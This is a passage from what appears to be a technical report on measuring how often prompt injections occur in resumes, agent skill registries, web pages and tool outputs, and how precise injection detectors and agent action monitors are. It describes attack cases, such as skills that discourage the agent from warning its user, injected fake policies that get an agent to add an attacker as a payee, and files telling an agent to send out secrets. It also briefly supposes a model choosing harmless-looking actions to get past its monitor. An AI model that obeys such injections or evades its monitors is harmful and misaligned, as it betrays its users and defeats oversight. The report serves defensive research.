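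Reports of growth in resume injections also need to be compared with the total number of resumes. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, reports a sevenfold rise in resume injections between July 2024 and November 2025. In the data set that covers those months, the share of resumes with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The number rose because hireEZ received many more resumes. A detector's operator would have more alarms to check, but a slightly smaller share of them would be real.

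Skill registries are another channel with higher rates than the web. A malicious skill can tell the agent to act against its user, run harmful code, or both. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They flagged 4,287 by searching for patterns of suspicious code and wording, supplemented by a language model. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection and 3.7% of the flagged skills.

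This count, which later papers often repeat, is a lower bound. The researchers ran each test for only 60 seconds. When they reviewed 413 of the skills that had shown no malicious behaviour, they classed 1.9% as missed attacks, a rate that would add about 80 to the total if it held for all such skills. Another 93% contained triggers that the test had never activated, so it is uncertain what those skills would do.

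The 157 also mix injection with conventional malware. At least 118 downloaded and ran outside code, while 24 tried to override the instructions of the user or the system. Counting only those 24 gives a rate of 0.024%. Many of the others used their instruction files to steer the agent less openly, for example by discouraging it from warning the user, so the right figure for injection is somewhere between 0.024% and the rate for all 157.

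Another survey found a similar rate. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, scripts and settings. They ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of these as malicious, a precision of 65%. The confirmed skills make up 0.27% of the collection, which again excludes malicious skills that the detector missed.

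These averages hide large differences over time. One actor had published 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, using a template that imitated well-known brands. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, confirmed 76 malicious skills (1.9%) in a collection of 3,984, most of it from the registry ClawHub. That rate is about twelve times the rate in Liu and colleagues' collection. One party had uploaded more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and likewise attributes them to a few large campaigns.

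The largest campaign, ClawHavoc, placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco estimate that these made up about 20% of the registry. That percentage fits a registry of about 4,000 skills, roughly its size at the start of February. By 9 March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub had 18,412 skills, and 800 would be about 4% of them.

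The rate also depends on when a skill is screened. Of the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed, only 8 were still available when they published. A scanner that checks new uploads would have received all 76, while someone installing a skill that week could have encountered only those 8 and any not yet discovered. Users who stick to popular skills may face even less risk, because the researchers' detectors for serious threats flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh.

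### Precision at the measured rates

The next table applies the odds formula to these rates for a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the detector's alarms would be real.

| Channel and definition | Base rate | Precision | False-alarm rate for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub items, hidden attacks | 0.3 per million | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
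| Web pages, any confirmed injection | 8 per million | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| Resumes, explicit instructions | 0.07% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Skills on two registries, malicious | 0.16% | 13% | 0.14% |
| Resumes, any deliberately hidden text | 1% | 48% | 0.9% |
| ClawHub during a campaign, malicious | 20% | 96% | 22% |

The same detector would be useless on web pages and very good on ClawHub during a campaign. This assumes its error rates are the same in both settings, which is a simplification, since the resume tests show how far a detection rate can fall when attacks change form. But the base rates differ so much that no plausible improvement in detection would make up for the difference.

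The published rates are also averages over whole archives and registries, so the rate in an operator's own traffic may be quite different. A company might see no injections for years if its agent reads only internal documents, but could see several a day if it invites the public to email the agent.

### Measuring the rate in one's own traffic

The share of items that a detector flags can be a misleading estimate of the base rate. Holzbauer and colleagues found that skill registries' own scanners marked 47% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious. Five scanners all checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then took 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged and compared each with the software project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious. An attacker could build an innocent-looking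 project, so the true number may be higher, but it is unlikely to be close to 2,887.

The most direct method is to draw items at random from the traffic and have people label them. This works if attacks are fairly common. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, the number of items an operator must label is about three divided by the base rate. That means 290 resumes at a rate of 1% or 1,900 skills at 0.16%, but 370,000 web pages at 8 per million. If a sample contains no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that the base rate is below three divided by the sample size. For example, a sample of 3,000 outputs with no attacks shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

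Human reviewers also raise false alarms. If one page in 124,000 is injected and a reviewer wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless pages as injected, the reviewer will raise about twelve false alarms for every real injection. Every apparent attack in a random sample therefore needs a second review.

If random sampling would take too many labels, an operator can correct the flagged share for the detector's errors. The share of items flagged, q, is the denominator of the precision formula, πD + (1 − π)F. Solving for the base rate π gives

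π = (q − F) / (D − F).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 0.30% of outputs and has a detection rate of 80%. If its false-alarm rate is 0.25%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.063%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.29%, the base rate is 0.013%, only a fifth as high. At 0.31%, the result is negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The estimate is less sensitive to errors in the detection rate. Halving that rate to 40% roughly doubles the estimated base rate.

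To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points, an operator would need about 260,000 items known to be harmless. Those items would also have to resemble the live traffic. The detector of Wang and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 5% on a benchmark of 200 skills, but it flagged only 0.41% of skills in the seven registries. Using the 5% in the formula therefore gives a negative base rate for the registries. The reviewers rejected 220 of the flags there, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%.

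Labelling a random sample of the flagged outputs avoids most of this problem. In the example above, about 17% of flagged outputs are real attacks if the false-alarm rate is 0.25%, and about 3% are if it is 0.29%. A reviewer who labels 500 of them would find about 84 attacks in the first case and 17 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. Multiplying the share of outputs that are flagged by the share of flagged outputs that are attacks gives the rate of caught attacks, and dividing that by the detection rate gives the base rate. This method takes 500 labels instead of 260,000 and needs no separate estimate of the false-alarm rate.

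The missed attacks are harder to count. If the detection rate is 80% and the base rate is 0.063%, only about one unflagged output in 8,000 is an attack. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of them will probably find no attacks, which leaves the detection rate almost as uncertain as before. Labels on flagged items therefore give a fairly firm lower limit for the base rate but no upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 62,029 resumes. They checked samples of the flagged resumes, and the results imply that about 724 of these, or 1.2% of all the resumes, contained hidden text. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 resumes that neither detector flagged and found no hidden text. However, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 missed cases. The share of resumes with hidden text could thus be anywhere from 1.2% to about 4%.

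The overlap between two detectors' results gives another estimate of how many cases both missed. In the resume study, one detector caught about 683 real cases and the other 558, with 517 in common. If the detectors miss cases independently, the first should catch the same share of all cases as it does of the second's cases, which is 517 out of 558. The total would then be about 737, and both detectors would have missed 13. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch carry marks from the first. But independence is doubtful here, because both detectors look for hidden text and used GPT-5. A trick that gets past one may well get past the other, in which case the true total would be higher.

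Separate estimates for each channel are more useful than a combined one. Suppose an agent service reads 990,000 web pages and 10,000 newly published skills a day. At the rates that Khodayari et al. and Liu et al. measured, the pages would contain about 8 injections and the skills about 16 malicious packages, or 24 attacks per million items. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 0.2% on the two channels combined, with about 10,000 false alarms a day. On the skills alone, its precision would be 13%, with about 100 false alarms a day. During a campaign like ClawHavoc, the rate among new skills could rise a hundredfold within weeks, so a sample from the previous month would badly underestimate it.

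## Measuring false alarms and detection on text the agent reads

Precision also depends on the detector's error rates, and published figures for these can be badly wrong for a given deployment. Meta reported that Prompt Guard, its first injection detector, caught 71% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues ran the same detector on different text, from their own benchmark, and it caught 13% of attacks at about the same false-alarm rate.

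### A procedure for one deployment

An operator therefore needs harmless items from the deployment's own traffic, and the simplest source is a random sample. In the example service, a sample of 100,000 outputs would contain about two attacks, so the operator can treat the whole sample as harmless at first. The operator can then review only the outputs the detector flags and remove any real attacks from the count of false alarms.

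Liu collected harmless tool outputs without using live traffic. AgentDojo and τ-bench both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without an LLM and recorded what the tools returned. The environment contained no attacks, so all 339 outputs from AgentDojo and all 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless. An operator with a test copy of its systems could replay recorded tasks in the same way.

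Replaying also gives reliable labels for attacks. Liu placed attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, repeated the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt searched the outputs for the attack text, but it failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long passages. It labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless, so correct detections of that attack would have counted as false alarms.

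The operator should set the threshold on one set of items and measure the error rates on another. A threshold chosen to give exactly 1% false alarms on the test items is fitted to chance features of that sample, and the detection rate measured there will probably be too high. Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test items and write that they should have used separate validation data. Liu did the same and notes that it favours the detectors. Near-copies also have to be kept in the same set. *PIDS-Bench* keeps all paraphrases of a source text together, and an operator could do the same with messages from one sender or pages from one site.

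Thresholds transfer poorly between models, even models of the same design. *PIDS-Bench* trained one classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Thresholds also transfer poorly between kinds of text. When Jacob and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of harmless text from applications, it flagged 1.6% of chat messages. An operator has to set the threshold again after every retraining, and may want a separate one for each kind of text.

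The last step is to report the detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate, because detection can drop sharply when false alarms are kept low. In one of Liu's AgentDojo tests, PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, caught 73% of the injected outputs at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20% of the 585 harmless outputs. With the threshold raised to flag only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones.

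### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A false-alarm rate is an average over different kinds of harmless text, and the rate can be many times higher on harmless text that is hard to classify than on the rest. *PIDS-Bench* measures false alarms on the two separately. The researchers divided its main collection of 35,000 prompts, about half of them injections, into training, validation and test sets. A further 1,472 prompts are all harmless but discuss subjects such as security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. The researchers selected 872 of these by topic from three public collections of chats and instructions, and wrote the other 600 themselves.

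They tested seven detectors. They had trained the first three in the table below on their own data. These are a model that weighs word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors, and the last two are more general safety classifiers.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Outside hard benign prompts flagged | Researchers' own hard benign prompts flagged |
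|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 24% | 10% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 score and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged nearly a third of the outside prompts about security and AI. Mislabelled attacks can't explain this, because a second person relabelled 200 of the hard benign prompts without seeing the original labels and agreed with the original label on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

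Vocabulary explains at least part of it. The researchers also tried a plain list of suspicious patterns. On the ordinary test it raised no false alarms and caught only 3.5% of the attacks, but it flagged 23% of the hard benign prompts. In the word-frequency model, "disregard", "system" and "hidden" count strongly towards an attack, and people who write about AI security often use these words. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85 out of 1. The researchers suspect that the two small language models rely on similar cues, but they haven't looked inside them to check.

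Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because many of DeBERTa's false alarms have scores near 1. In one training run, 63% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, with very few in between. Across all thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa's lowest false-alarm rate on the outside prompts was 23%.

They then tried to reduce false alarms by retraining the models with 419 hard benign examples, which were harmless prompts about security written in the same style as their own test prompts. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on the prompts they had written fell from 48% to 0.1%. On the outside prompts, it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, a difference within the variation between training runs. DistilBERT's rate on the outside prompts fell from 46% to 39%, but this too could be chance. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made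 no consistent difference.

The models had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt, and real users write differently. Many of the outside prompts are phrased as instructions, such as asking the model to take on a persona or to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59% of these and 25% of the others. The source of a prompt also mattered, though less. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chats from which the training data included no harmless examples. It flagged 18% and 5% of the prompts from the other two collections, from which the training data included paraphrased examples. This suggests that training on hard benign text from the right source might help where the researchers' own text did not, but they didn't test this. Such a test would be especially useful to operators, who can collect this kind of text from their own false alarms.

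The researchers warn that these figures are not estimates of the false-alarm rate in deployment, because they chose the prompts to provoke errors. The rate in deployment is an average of the rates on ordinary and hard harmless items, weighted by how common each kind is. DeBERTa's rates are 1.2% on ordinary items and 31% on hard ones, so its overall false-alarm rate is 1.5% if one harmless item in a hundred is hard, 4.3% if one in ten is, and 16% if half are, as might happen at a security company.

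If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and all the harmless prompts are ordinary, DeBERTa's precision is 0.070, the 7% given earlier, and DistilBERT's is 0.038. If a tenth of the harmless prompts were like the outside hard prompts, DeBERTa's precision would be about 0.02. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar drop in records of agents' actions. At a 2% attack rate, one monitor's precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard.

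A detector can raise false alarms on text that has nothing to do with security. The word-frequency model in *PIDS-Bench* flagged none of 250 harmless medical passages but 25% of 250 passages from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A law firm that installed it would therefore see false alarms much more often than a hospital would.

### Tool outputs

The prompts in *PIDS-Bench* are mostly things a person might type to a chatbot, while an agent reads records, lists and confirmations, usually in a data format such as JSON or YAML. The format alone can trigger a detector. DeBERTa flagged 38% of the hard benign prompts as written, but 72% of a sample that the researchers wrapped in JSON.

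Liu found many false alarms on tool outputs with no suspicious content. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so it would have passed a test on prose. But it blocked 69.1% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks in the earlier comparison of stopped tasks.

The table gives results for eight of the fifteen detectors. BIPIA, an older benchmark, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

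| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged at default threshold: AgentDojo, τ-bench | Caught at 1% false alarms: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0%, 0.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9%, 0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5%, 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6%, 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0%, 0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
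| Sheltron | 10.6%, 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5%, 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1%, 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Someone choosing a detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which ranks thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For detection rates, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, neither distinguishable from chance. For false-alarm rates, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. A detector that raises many false alarms on one agent's tool outputs will probably do so on another's, but its detection rate on one set of attacks is a weak predictor of its rate on another.

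Liu searched PIGuard's published training data to find out why it does so well on BIPIA, and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half. Its score of 95.1% is for the test half alone, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks, but it had been trained on the same kind of text from the same generator.

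A second search showed that PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in Liu's τ-bench data, which come from InjecAgent, another public benchmark. In the training data they were short prompts, while in τ-bench they are inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't, so training on the wording did not improve detection once the surrounding text had changed. Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, so this comparison could miss a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

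Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its detector's training data. Liu searched the five sources in that data that contain attacks on agents and found nothing from BIPIA, AgentDojo's attack templates or InjecAgent. The detector had, however, been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which resemble what an agent reads. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs. The evidence is suggestive, since only two of the fifteen detectors had enough published data to search and the searches could find only exact copies.

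Detection also depends on what the attacker wants. Some BIPIA attacks ask the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the others at most 20%. Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. On BIPIA, one of them caught over 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that change how the assistant answers, like the calendar note that asks for the word "pineapple". Liu had asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, and they might have caught more if asked a different question.

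Some false alarms are easy to remove. Stripping the YAML field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20% to 6.7% at its default threshold, with almost no effect on detection. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But even with the field names removed, PIGuard caught only 3% of the AgentDojo attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

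These are simulated systems with made-up records, and real tool outputs are messier. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and another position could have favoured other detectors. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker who adapts. This doesn't affect the false-alarm rates, which don't depend on an attacker.

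### How far training can lower the false-alarm rate

Most of the detectors above were not designed for very low false-alarm rates. Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield for such rates, and it is the best evidence that a detector can achieve them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 examples, half harmless and half attacks, drawn from ordinary chat and from applications. They tested it on different data sets, with different phrases introducing the injected instructions. The last two columns below apply the odds formula at the example service's base rate and at the rate of malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in two registries.

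| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Precision at 20 per million | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 0.19% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 0.35% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 1.9% | 60% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best earlier detector in the comparison, Prompt Guard, caught 9.4% of attacks. Part of PromptShield's improvement came from the size of the model. A version with 61 million parameters caught only 7.6% of attacks even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The training data also mattered a lot. ProtectAI v2 and one version of PromptShield start from the same 184-million-parameter DeBERTa model, but at 1% false alarms ProtectAI v2 caught 2% of attacks and PromptShield caught 43%.

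A version trained without any chat did better still on application text, catching 70.9% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, compared with 53.7% for the general version. It raised more false alarms on chat, 0.32% instead of 0.06%, but that doesn't matter to an operator whose detector never sees chat.

In the table, lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% loses more than a quarter of the detections, so precision rises by less than half. The last row is also unreliable, because the test set had about 24,000 items, so a rate of 0.05% corresponds to at most twelve harmless items, and Jacob and colleagues picked the threshold on the same test set. Their attacks were fairly uniform, and several construction methods appeared in both training and testing. They left out tool calls and attacks optimised by computer against a model.

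Training on the right text also worked for web pages. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They rewrote each page to remove private information and made two copies, one with the injection and one without. The copies are otherwise identical, so a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks.

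Large general-purpose models raised many false alarms on the clean copies when the researchers asked them to look for injections. GPT-6 Astra flagged between 13.8% and 15.1%, depending on the page format, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged between 3.8% and 4.8%. The researchers also trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters on other pairs from the collection. It flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages and caught about 98% of the attacks, but it flagged 7.4% of the same clean pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. An operator should therefore test a detector on the format its agent receives.

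The comparison favours the small detector because it was trained on nearly 30,000 pairs from the same source and the large models weren't. PIGuard had the same advantage on BIPIA. The clean pages also derive from pages that had already aroused suspicion, so the false-alarm rates might be lower on ordinary browsing.

A smaller study, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), points the other way. Akinrele and Gowda trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar test sets. A different detector had the best F1 score on each set. On a set with hard benign text, a simple word-frequency model had the best F1 score, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 35% on average over three training runs, with large differences between runs. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses ProtectAI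 v2. At 1% false alarms it caught none of the attacks in the hard set, but on a set of standard injections it caught more than any of their own leading models.

This study tells us more about how unreliable a single benchmark is than about what training can achieve, because the training set was tiny and much of it was requests for harmful content, which are not prompt injections in the sense used here. The LLM Guard result doesn't have that weakness, since Akinrele and Gowda tested the scanner as its developers supply it.

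The optimistic and pessimistic readings of all this differ over what the good results have in common.

| | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | Better data and a larger model raised detection about sevenfold at 0.1% false alarms | Even at 0.05%, about 98% of alarms would be false in the example service |
| Horizon-Labs | It led on two agent benchmarks that shared no known text with its training data | It caught 38% on BIPIA, where the inputs look different |
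| Hard benign text | Training removed nearly all false alarms on one kind | The false alarms on text from real users remained |
| Browser pages | A small, cheap detector beat much larger models | It had trained on pages from the same collection |

Liu's finding that the form of the training inputs matters is consistent with two explanations of false alarms. They may come mostly from unsuitable training data, in which case an operator could reduce them by training on text from its own logs. Or detectors may learn what a particular collection looks like, in which case the errors would return whenever the text changes. None of these studies tested whether a detector trained on an operator's own text would keep its low false-alarm rate on later text, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

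The optimists have the better case where attacks are fairly common. If PromptShield's error rates held on agent skills, most of its alarms there would be real, and an operator could work with that. The dispute matters little for the open web, because half of all alarms on web pages would be real only at a false-alarm rate below about 0.001%, and none of these studies measured a useful detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 0.05%.

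Chen and colleagues also provide rare data on alarms in actual use. They collected every page that the browser agent's classifier had flagged, plus a sample of pages that matched any of 25 suspicious patterns. Three language models then judged about 1.09 million of these candidates and confirmed injections in 5.3%. The classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of the pages, so even if it had flagged every confirmed injection, its precision would have been only about 10%. The judges also make mistakes, but they would have to be wrong about hundreds of thousands of pages for most of the classifier's flags to be correct.

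### How many harmless items a test needs

Showing that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate requires a great many harmless test items. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless items. If its true false-alarm rate is F, the probability of this result is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nF) when F is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a detector with a rate of 3/n would raise no false alarms only about 5% of the time. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The same limit applies to the base rate of attacks when a random sample contains none.

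| Harmless items, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms a day in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 72,000 |
| 339 | 0.9% | 8,800 |
| 1,533 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first three rows are real test sizes. One of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets has 40 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would be less than half a prompt. Liu's clean AgentDojo set has 339 outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms a day in the example service. On the larger τ-bench set it flagged 0.7%, which would be about 7,000 a day and is statistically compatible with the AgentDojo result.

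If the detector raises some false alarms, the limit is higher, at about 4.7/n after one and 10.5/n after five. *PVDetector* (2026), which presents a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets thresholds to allow at most 1% false alarms on 100 harmless queries. That permits one false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%.

Small samples also make the detection rate unstable, because the threshold then depends on a handful of harmless items. One of Liu's two judges gave a few harmless outputs very high scores, and its detection rate on AgentDojo at 1% false alarms was 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%. To set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, an operator needs 10,000 harmless items to expect even one above it, and perhaps 100,000 for a steady result.

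The 3/n rule assumes independent items, but outputs from the same task or website often aren't independent. Liu's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks. If a detector tended to flag all of a task's outputs or none, the sample would count as closer to 97 items than 339, and a clean result would rule out only rates above 3%. A sample of 300,000 outputs can have the same problem if most of them are near-copies of a few hundred forms. Samples should therefore be spread over many users, sources and days.

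The large service in our example screens 300,000 items in about seven hours. Its operator can run the detector without letting it block anything, and have people review only what it flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, they would review about three harmless outputs, plus any real attacks it flagged. If the detector is much worse than hoped, the operator will see too many flags within minutes. A small company whose agent reads 500 documents a day would need almost two years to screen 300,000. It may have to settle for showing that the rate is below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 documents.

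The detection rate is harder to measure, because live traffic contains too few attacks and test attacks are often variations on a few patterns. The 432 injected outputs in Liu's main AgentDojo test came from just three attack templates. Horizon-Labs caught 82% of them, and 88% when the test used five other templates from the same benchmark. On BIPIA, where the attacks had different authors and aims, it caught 38%. Testing more attacks built from the original three templates would have narrowed the confidence interval around 82% without revealing this drop.

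## Monitors that watch what the agent does

Detectors that scan incoming text often miss attacks with unfamiliar wording or form. An action monitor may still catch them, because an agent usually has to call a tool to obey an injection, however the injection is worded.

### The case for judging actions

In an example from OpenAI's guardrail documentation, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the agent calls the weather tool but also tries to wire money to an unknown recipient. The monitor can flag the transfer without information about what prompted it, because answering a question about the weather doesn't require one. Anthropic makes the same argument for the classifier that approves actions in its programming agent, Claude Code. If a file contains instructions to send the project's secret settings to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier can block the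 attempt without access to the file.

Harmless text about prompt injection should also cause fewer false alarms. An agent that summarises an article on injection makes the same calls as one that summarises a recipe. Liu tested detectors that read incoming text, and they flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs, partly because of the outputs' format. A monitor that never reads the outputs can't wrongly flag them.

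### What the monitor gives up

Some injections cause no suspicious tool call. The calendar note containing an instruction to say "pineapple", for example, changes only the agent's reply. Other injections alter a call the user requested. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay an invoice, and injected text gets the agent to use the wrong account number. The monitor sees a payment, which the user did request. To check the account number, the monitor would have to read the tool output it came from, which also contains the attacker's text.

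Developers have made this trade-off differently. Anthropic keeps tool output away from its classifier and accepts that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query result from one it made up. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar reviewer in the Codex programming agent, lists tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs. These outputs give the reviewer more evidence but also expose it to hostile text.

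A monitor that reads finished sessions detects a hijack only after the damage is done. Checking each tool call can prevent the damage, but the agent has to wait for each check. OpenAI's guardrail takes a median of about 1.5 seconds per check with its default model, which would add roughly 34 seconds to a coding session with 23 tool calls, the median.

Successful hijacks are rarer than attempts, so the base rate is lower for a monitor that looks for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation, commissioned by the company, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. With no additional safeguards, 19% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models.

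The example service has 20,000 sessions a day, 20 of which contain an injected output. If 19% of injections worked, about four sessions a day would be hijacked, or one in 5,300. If 0.09% worked, there would be one hijack every 56 days, or one in 1.1 million sessions. A monitor that flagged 1% of harmless sessions would then raise about 11,000 false alarms for every hijack. The monitor's precision therefore falls as the agent gets better at resisting injection, although each true alarm still points to an attack that worked.

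A model that itself worked against its monitor would be harder still to catch, because it could choose actions that look harmless.

### An audit and two benchmarks

Published evaluations seldom show how well monitors work when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' behaviour. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit found these evaluations through targeted searches, so it may have missed others.

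The researchers then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. One was *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote every session, including the tools' replies. In one attacked session, a user asks about a loan, and the agent looks up the fees and receives a fake security policy along with the figures. The agent treats the policy as real and registers the attacker as a payment recipient.

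AgentDrift also has 1,500 hard benign sessions. In one, a colleague's email mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what the user asked. Another 1,500 sessions contain an injection that the agent resists.

For the other benchmark, AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2024 or early 2025. After dropping very short runs, they had 2,294 sessions in which an attack had succeeded and 392 with no attack. One model, GPT-4o, accounted for 81% of the successful attacks, so the results are better evidence about hijacks of that model than about hijacks in general.

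### Precision when one session in fifty is hijacked

The detectors range from simple statistics to language models. Three of them don't use the content of a session. The first uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. The second adds a count of how often the agent used each tool. The third, a small neural network, also uses the order of the calls. A word-frequency model uses everything in the session, including the injected text.

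The last detector is AlignmentCheck, the auditing component of LlamaFirewall. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The researchers ran it with two models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They gave it the user's request and the tool calls but no tool output.

Each trained detector's threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck was run with its released rule, which flags a session if the model flags any step. The table shows the results on AgentDrift and the precision they imply if 2% of sessions are hijacked.

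| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Order of calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
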